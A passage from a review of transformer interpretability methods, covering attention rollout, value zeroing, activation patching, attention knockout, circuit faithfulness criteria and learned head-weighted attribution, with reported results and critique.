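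The correction makes a considerable difference in BERT. Earlier researchers had found that BERT gives very large weights to punctuation and to the separator token that marks the end of a passage, yet changing the separator's weights hardly affected the model's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors these weights multiply are short. For the separator, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two largely cancel. Rarer words also tended to have longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75), while the weights showed almost no such pattern. However, length does not indicate direction, so two long vectors may push the model towards opposite answers.

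In a second paper, *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021), Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues checked the 0.5 share that Abnar and Zuidema's formula gives the shortcut. They measured how much of a position's new vector comes from other positions, taking into account layer normalization, which rescales each vector. The formula implies about 49% for BERT and 48% for RoBERTa, a similar model, but the measured averages were 19% and 16%. The shortcut evidently contributes much more than half. In the two-word example, raising its share from 0.5 to 0.8 would raise word 1's rollout score from 0.585 to about 0.80.

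Rollout also gives the same explanation for every class and cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) made both criticisms in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* and replaced the attention matrices with class-specific ones. Their method assigns a relevance of 1 to the chosen class and passes it backwards through every layer, including the feed-forward layers, dividing it among each layer's inputs according to their contributions. At each attention matrix, it multiplies the relevance by the gradient of the class score, discards negative values and averages over heads. It then adds the identity matrix to each resulting matrix and multiplies these matrices across layers, as rollout does.

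They tested this on a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens, by masking the most relevant pixels first and measuring the area under the accuracy curve. Lower is better. Final-layer attention scored 24.0, rollout 20.1 and the new method 17.0. When Chefer and colleagues used their relevance and gradients in the last layer alone, with no multiplication across layers, the score was still 18.0. Most of the gain therefore came from knowing what the weights were doing for the chosen class, and tracing them back through the network added about one point. This fits the 2019 experiments, in which combining attention with gradients improved on attention alone. (Their tests against object outlines and human-marked passages measure plausibility more than faithfulness.)

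Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, made a similar change to flow, using the product of weight and gradient as the capacity. When the maximum flow is computed for all words at once, there can be more than one solution. In the two-word example, the total flow from position 1 is then 1.0, but word 1 can receive anything from 0.45 to 0.75 of it, with the rest going to word 2, so either word could rank first. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht also added a penalty for flows near the limits of their pipes, which leaves a single solution.

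Rollout did poorly in their comparison. The table shows how much the predicted class's probability fell on average as they masked between 10% and 90% of the tokens, starting with the highest-ranked. A larger fall is better.

| Dataset | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow, attention only | Flow, attention × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.348 | 0.322 | 0.371 | 0.427 |
| IMDB | 0.329 | 0.354 | 0.313 | 0.498 |
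| Yelp | 0.383 | 0.260 | 0.398 | 0.429 |
| Amazon | 0.353 | 0.304 | 0.388 | 0.439 |
| AG News | 0.301 | 0.249 | 0.352 | 0.398 |

On four of the five datasets, rollout did worse than the raw attention weights it was meant to improve on. Flow with attention alone did modestly better than raw attention on four, and adding gradients helped on all five.

### Value zeroing

Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, applied erasure within a layer. To measure how much position i depends on word j, they set word j's value vector to zero, keep the attention weights unchanged, and run the rest of the layer, including the feed-forward network. The score is the cosine distance between the new and original output vectors at position i. Deleting the word from the layer's input would also have changed the attention weights, and therefore how the layer mixes words. The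 method covers the whole layer, but it doesn't measure how much the change in the output vector affects the model's answer.

They tested it on BERT with sentences in which one word determines whether a masked word should be singular or plural. Raw attention picked out the decisive word less well than random scores did. They then used rollout to combine each method's scores across layers and correlated the results with the effect of blanking out each word.

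| Scores combined by rollout | BERT as pretrained | BERT fine-tuned on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Attention weights | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Vector length | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Vector length with residual and normalization | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| Value zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The second row comes closest to repeating Abnar and Zuidema's experiment on a widely used model, but the correlation of 0.71 disappears. The tasks are closely related, but Abnar and Zuidema's model had six layers and was trained only to predict verb number, whereas BERT has twelve and was pretrained on general text. Their best result probably depends more on that small model than on any general property of rollout.

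Including more of the layer did not steadily improve the scores either. Vector length scored lower once it included the residual connection and normalization. Mohebbi and colleagues argue that this measure attributes everything in the residual connection to the word at that position, although the vector it carries already contains context from earlier layers. Value zeroing scored highest, but its correlation of 0.31 is still weak.

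### What rollout measures

Rollout remains popular. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, lists rollout and relevance propagation as two methods that have become standard for transformers. Rollout has had some success with images. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), it scored 0.211 on a deletion test of a small vision transformer, against 0.367 for final-layer attention, where lower is better. On a second dataset, MVTec, it again did better than final-layer attention but worse than RISE, a method that masks random parts of the image and records the output. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast MRI, describes rollout as "empirically motivated and not theoretically justified".

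Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, supply some of the missing theory. Every row of a rollout matrix is a weighted average of rows from the layers below, and repeated averaging tends to make rows alike. They measure how much the rows still differ with the Dobrushin coefficient, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two most different rows. In the two-word example, the rollout rows are (0.585, 0.415) and (0.375, 0.625), so the coefficient is 0.21, compared with 0.7 for the first layer alone.

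They trained transformers of 3 to 20 layers to predict people's ages from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements. The coefficient of the average rollout matrix was 0.17 with three layers, 0.0008 with eleven and about 0.0000015 with twenty, although the models' accuracy hardly changed. In the deeper models, rollout gives nearly the same ranking for every starting position, so it shows almost nothing about what a particular position drew on. Some of this may be an artefact of the assumed 0.5. If the shortcut carries as much in these models as it does in BERT, their actual vectors mix more slowly than rollout implies.

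The shared ranking has some meaning, since it was far less uniform in trained models than in untrained ones. Its top six measurements overlapped by 50 to 78% on average with those of a gradient-based method, but across all 72 measurements the correlation was close to zero. Biccari and colleagues conclude that rollout describes how attention spreads information between positions, and that its scores should not be read as causes of a prediction or as a faithful account of the whole model. They had real data from only one biomedical cohort, plus a synthetic dataset, and trained three models per depth. But the conclusion rests mainly on the fact that the formula omits value vectors, normalization and feed-forward layers.

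Serrano wrote in 2024 that attention research since 2019, including both papers by Kobayashi and colleagues, had produced "similarly mixed results", and the later evidence on rollout fits that description. Serrano saw the number of attention mechanisms as an obstacle, and that number is large even in BERT. The standard version has 12 layers of 12 heads, and each head produces a distribution for every token. A passage of 122 tokens therefore has more than 17,000 distributions, compared with one per text in a flat 2019 classifier. Rollout reduces these distributions to one ranking by averaging the heads, so it treats a head that matters to the decision the same as one that does not. Serrano observes that much of the other research looks for broad patterns in the weights, such as how close the matrices are to diagonal, and seldom links a specific matrix to a specific output.

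## From reading attention weights to intervening in the model

Rollout averages the heads, so it cannot show which of them affects an output. Researchers can find out by changing what a head does and watching the output. Reading the weights is not enough, because a weight can correlate with the output without influencing it when both depend on the same input. *CRAFT* (2026), a study of failures in medical vision-language models, explains this with a causal graph. If a feature U of the input affects both a head's output h and the answer Y, then h and Y will correlate even if h has no effect on Y. Setting h to a chosen value breaks its dependence on U, so any resulting change in Y must come from h.

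Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) brought this distinction to the attention debate in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*. They used the philosopher James Woodward's standard, which requires an intervention to be "surgical", meaning that it holds the other relevant causes constant. They count both Jain and Wallace's experiments and Serrano and Smith's as attempted interventions, but argue that neither set was surgical, because the attention layer depends on earlier layers that the experimenters could not control. They conclude that attention cannot provide causal explanations.

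This conclusion is too strong for the 2019 erasure test. Serrano and Smith kept every encoder vector fixed, so the only unavoidable side effect of removing a weight was that the remaining weights grew. Grimsley and colleagues are right about the narrower claim that an experiment on the weights alone cannot show how a word affects the output through the encoder. They also write that the 2019 weights "do not impact output", but removing the top weight flipped decisions several times as often as removing a random one.

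The effect of an intervention also depends on the task. Bastings and Filippova point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) that uniform attention weights make a translation model considerably worse, while random weights hardly affect text classification.

### Activation patching

Anyone who deletes an internal value must put something in its place, and zero is an arbitrary choice. Activation patching takes the replacement from another run of the same model:

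1. Run the model on a "clean" text and record its answer.
2. Run it on a "corrupted" text, which is similar but calls for a different answer, and store the internal values.
3. Run the clean text again, overwrite one chosen value with the stored one, and recompute everything that depends on it.
4. Measure how much the answer has changed.

Researchers also do the reverse, copying clean values into a corrupted run to see which of them restore the original answer.

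Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used patching to study GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. Each prompt was an unfinished sentence about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a store, and the sentence stops after "John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". They measured the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the correct name minus its score for the other name. It averaged 3.56, and the correct name scored higher in 99.3% of prompts.

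They suspected that four heads reduced later heads' attention to the repeated name by passing on two signals, the name's identity and its position. To separate these signals, they replaced the four heads' outputs with those from prompts in which one or both signals differed. The table gives the resulting logit differences.

| Name signal | Position signal unchanged | Position signal reversed |
|---|---|---|
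| Unchanged | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

When the difference is below zero, the model prefers the wrong name. Reversing the position signal was enough to cause this, while reversing the name signal only halved the difference. Reading the attention weights could not have separated these two effects, because a single weight multiplies a vector that carries both signals.

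### Attention knockout

Patching replaces a component's output, whereas attention knockout cuts the link between two positions. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, cut a link by setting its score to minus infinity before the softmax, the step that turns scores into weights. If k is the blocked position, exp(sₖ) becomes 0, and every other weight becomes

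αᵢ′ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ≠ₖ exp(sⱼ) = αᵢ / (1 − αₖ)

This is exactly the 2019 operation of zeroing a weight and renormalising the rest. (Value zeroing blocks the same link but leaves the other weights unscaled.)

Unlike Serrano and Smith, who removed items from a single summary vector followed only by a classification layer, Geva and colleagues blocked links between chosen positions, in all heads of several neighbouring layers, and let the later layers recompute. They also chose the links to test a hypothesis about where information travels, rather than to evaluate a ranking by weight.

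They used prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". They tested two models, a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion, each on about 1,200 prompts that it had completed correctly. When they stopped the last position from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35 to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The models therefore seem to collect information about the relation first and about the subject afterwards.

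The 2019 problem remains, since finding a critical link does not show which word was critical. The vector at the end of a link contains much more than its own word. Geva and colleagues found that by the upper layers, the vector at the last subject token encoded many facts about the subject. They traced this mainly to the early feed-forward layers. Switching those off cut their measure of stored facts by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for attention layers. Information may also have leaked to other positions in earlier layers, which is why they blocked several layers at once.

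The relative contributions of attention and feed-forward layers to factual recall also vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) applied knockout to newer models and found that in those based on Qwen, early attention layers contributed more to recall at the last subject token than feed-forward layers did.

### Circuits and three criteria for them

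Wang and colleagues wanted to explain the whole behaviour, not just find important parts. They proposed a circuit of 26 heads, each included only at the positions where it mattered, so the circuit covered 1.1% of all head-position pairs. Some heads detect a repeated name, others use this to steer attention away from that name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

Wang and colleagues still read attention weights after patching had identified the name movers. On average, these heads gave the correct name a weight of 0.59, which suggested what they do. Wang and colleagues then calculated what each of these heads would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five words in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

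Intervening in the model matters because an attention pattern does not show the direction of its effect. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) compared 180 small transformers, some with heads whose attention patterns followed the hierarchical structure of the input. Replacing the attention weights with uniform ones made models with one type of hierarchical head behave less hierarchically, and models with another type more hierarchically.

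To test the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over prompts containing three unrelated names. This keeps general information, such as the grammar of the sentence, but removes information about which name is repeated. In the table, M is the full model, C is the circuit, and F is the average logit difference.

| Criterion | What it requires | Result |
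|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | F(C) is close to F(M) | The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the original 3.56 |
| Completeness | C and M stay close after the same set K of circuit heads is removed from both, whatever K is | For the worst sets found, the gap reached 3.09 |
| Minimality | For every head in C, there is a set K such that removing the head after K changes F noticeably | Every head changed F by at least 1% of the original |

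"Faithfulness" here means only that the circuit and the model give similar outputs, which doesn't show that the circuit describes how the model works. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, each sufficient for the task. Either one alone would pass the faithfulness test perfectly but be only half the explanation. The completeness test would reveal the missing half, because the model would still work without the known circuit. In GPT-2 small, a simpler circuit had a smaller faithfulness gap (0.1) than the full one, but removing random components showed more easily that it was incomplete.

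Minimality resembles the 2019 search for small flipping sets, in which Serrano and Smith looked for a few items whose removal changes a decision. Wang and colleagues instead started with a proposed set and checked that each member contributes something once certain others are removed. This check does not rule out a smaller circuit that would work as well. Both methods handle redundancy in much the same way, by removing substitutes until the effect of the remaining parts shows. Neither method can test every subset, so Serrano and Smith followed rankings, while Wang and colleagues tried random sets, whole types of head and a step-by-step search for the worst case.

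Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. The circuit relies on detecting repetition, so they added a sentence that repeated the correct name. The model then preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of prompts, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated the other name. They concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, but the control at least shows that merely adding a sentence did not cause the errors.

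### Compensation and the choice of replacement

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which had little direct effect on the answer before the knockout, took over the copying. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned this because dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, makes backups useful, but they did not test the idea.

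This problem is harder than the redundancy in the 2019 test. In that test, only a fixed classification layer followed the deletion, so no other component could change its behaviour in response. Any substitute for a deleted sentence was already present in the remaining vectors. In a transformer, later heads receive altered inputs and may behave differently than usual. A small effect can therefore mean that a component is unimportant or that others have compensated for its removal.

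*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) compares this with experiments on zebra finches. Suddenly silencing a brain region disrupts the birds' song, but they recover after permanent damage to the same region. The paper also cites Rushing and Nanda's finding that the amount of compensation in language models varies between inputs. An intervention can therefore show that a component matters without showing what it does.

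The result also depends on how researchers remove a component. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method. Researchers can replace a component's output with zero, noise, an average or its output on another input. They can make this change for every later component or only along one connection, and at every word or only at some. Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores for known circuits were highly sensitive to such choices.

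The choice of replacement partly determines what the circuit has to do. If the rest of the model keeps its average values, it still supplies the grammar, and the circuit only has to find the name. If the rest is set to zero, the circuit has to supply the grammar too. Serrano and Smith faced a smaller version of this problem when they decided to renormalise, but they had far fewer options because they were working with one layer and one vector.

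Scores also depend on the prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used an automatic method to find circuits containing 5% of GPT-2's connections. The circuit for the two-person name task scored 0.07 for faithfulness on that task's prompts, but a circuit for a variant labelled "letter" scored 0.42 on the same prompts. A low score may therefore only mean that the search missed a better circuit.

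### How far the 2019 paper caused the shift

Kadem and Zheng write that doubts about attention as an explanation ultimately motivated the move to intervening on heads. Little in the citations supports this, at least for Serrano and Smith. The first version of Wang and colleagues' paper cites Jain and Wallace as a warning that explanations can mislead, but does not cite Serrano and Smith. Geva and colleagues use arithmetically the same operation as Serrano and Smith but do not cite them, and instead credit knockout methods in genetics and the work of Wang and colleagues.

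In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a separate origin. (Wiegreffe also co-wrote *Attention is not not Explanation*.) Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for work on image models that OpenAI researchers published from March 2020. He wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight important pixels and were attracting growing scepticism. The movement turned to language models in 2021. Many of its members came from outside natural language processing and shared their work on blogs and forums. The 2025 survey *Unboxing the Black Box* likewise describes two communities that at first worked mostly apart.

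Researchers in natural language processing contributed to the later methods by another route. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the first use of activation patching on neural networks to two 2020 papers, by Vig and colleagues and by Geiger and colleagues. But a popular guide to mechanistic interpretability attributed the technique to a 2022 paper, which suggests that some newcomers knew little of the earlier work.

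The 2019 paper is therefore better seen as an early example of intervention than as the cause of the later work. But it clearly influenced the debate about attention itself. Grimsley and colleagues built their argument on it and on Jain and Wallace's paper, and Saphra and Wiegreffe cite it among the studies that showed the limits of attention as an explanation.

### Redirecting attention

If attention weights cause a behaviour, changing them should change the behaviour in a predictable way. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested this for function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation marks). They hypothesised that these tokens pass context along a sentence, so more attention to them should improve predictions. They added a constant of up to 2 to these tokens' attention scores before the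 softmax, in every layer and head.

At the highest setting, mean attention to function tokens rose by 16 to 24%, but predictions mostly did not improve. GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model showed no significant gain. OPT-1.3B gained up to 2.82 percentage points at short distances but lost up to 1.53 at longer ones. A 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model got worse by up to 5.03 points, though both LLaMA results rest on only two random seeds. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes what a model does without controlling it, and that function tokens contribute through the information in their vectors.

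The experiment supports this only weakly. Dangal and Shakya checked the rise in attention at a distance of 5 tokens, but the most important null results are at 40 to 90. The rise is also surprisingly small, since adding 2 to a score multiplies its weight relative to an unchanged one by e², or about 7.4. Pushing every head in the same direction may also help some and harm others, so the result is weak evidence about individual heads.

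A second experiment supports their conclusion less than they claim. They measured how often a model ranked the correct name above three distractors. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0% of trials and the smaller LLaMA in 58.5%. They present this as the opposite of what one would expect from the attention weights, but OPT's attention had fallen by 82% at that distance and LLaMA's by 90%, so the model that kept more of its attention also did better. Better evidence for their view is that OPT's success rate rose from 36.0% at 10 tokens to 84.0% at 80 while its attention fell, although the spacing between the facts also changed.

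A more targeted intervention had a clear effect. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) studied models that perform hidden reasoning steps before answering questions about images. The experimenters took examples that the models answered correctly only with these steps, removed the steps, and changed where the models attended in the image when answering. They did this only in selected layers and kept the total attention to the image constant. The change recovered some of the correct answers, but even an ideal distribution of attention recovered only 49 to 60% of them. In these models, attention therefore caused only part of the improvement from the hidden steps.

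### Learning which heads to trust

Attention weights can still be useful for predicting the results of an intervention. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, wanted to know which parts of a text had influenced a language model's answer. Deleting parts and rerunning the model gives good estimates but takes dozens of runs per answer. Averaging attention over all heads is cheap, but works for some models and fails badly for others. They therefore learned how much to trust each head. If aₗₕ(i) is the attention that head h in layer l gives to source i, averaged over the words of the answer, then

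score(i) = Σₗₕ θₗₕ aₗₕ(i)

where θₗₕ is a learned coefficient for that head. To learn the coefficients, they took 2,000 examples and made 32 random deletions in each, removing every source with probability one half. They then adjusted the coefficients until the summed scores of the remaining sources correlated as closely as possible with the probability of the original answer. This costs about 64,000 runs of the model, but only once. Afterwards, scoring a new answer takes less than half as long as a single run.

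They tested the method on three models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, using 400 examples from each of six datasets. It consistently predicted the effects of deletions better than average attention or gradients did, and about as well as a separate model fitted to many deletions for each answer. It worked nearly as well when they learned the coefficients from general instructions instead of the task itself. Using the scores to discard less relevant passages before a model answered questions also improved its answers.

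Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite Serrano and Smith, and their result does not reverse the 2019 comparison between attention and gradients. Their gradient baseline sums absolute values for each input token, which discards the direction of the effect. The 2019 gradients instead measured how each attention weight changed the winning class's probability. The new method also needs deletions to learn which heads are informative, so it does not show that anyone could read importance directly from the weights. The researchers acknowledge that it misses interactions between words and cannot fully separate evidence for the word the model produced from evidence for close alternatives.

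*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to images. It uses one attention feature for each of 1,152 heads to estimate the effect of removing an image region while the model is still generating its answer. The estimator learns only from samples with correct final answers, so its reliability is less certain when the model is wrong, which may be when an explanation is most useful.
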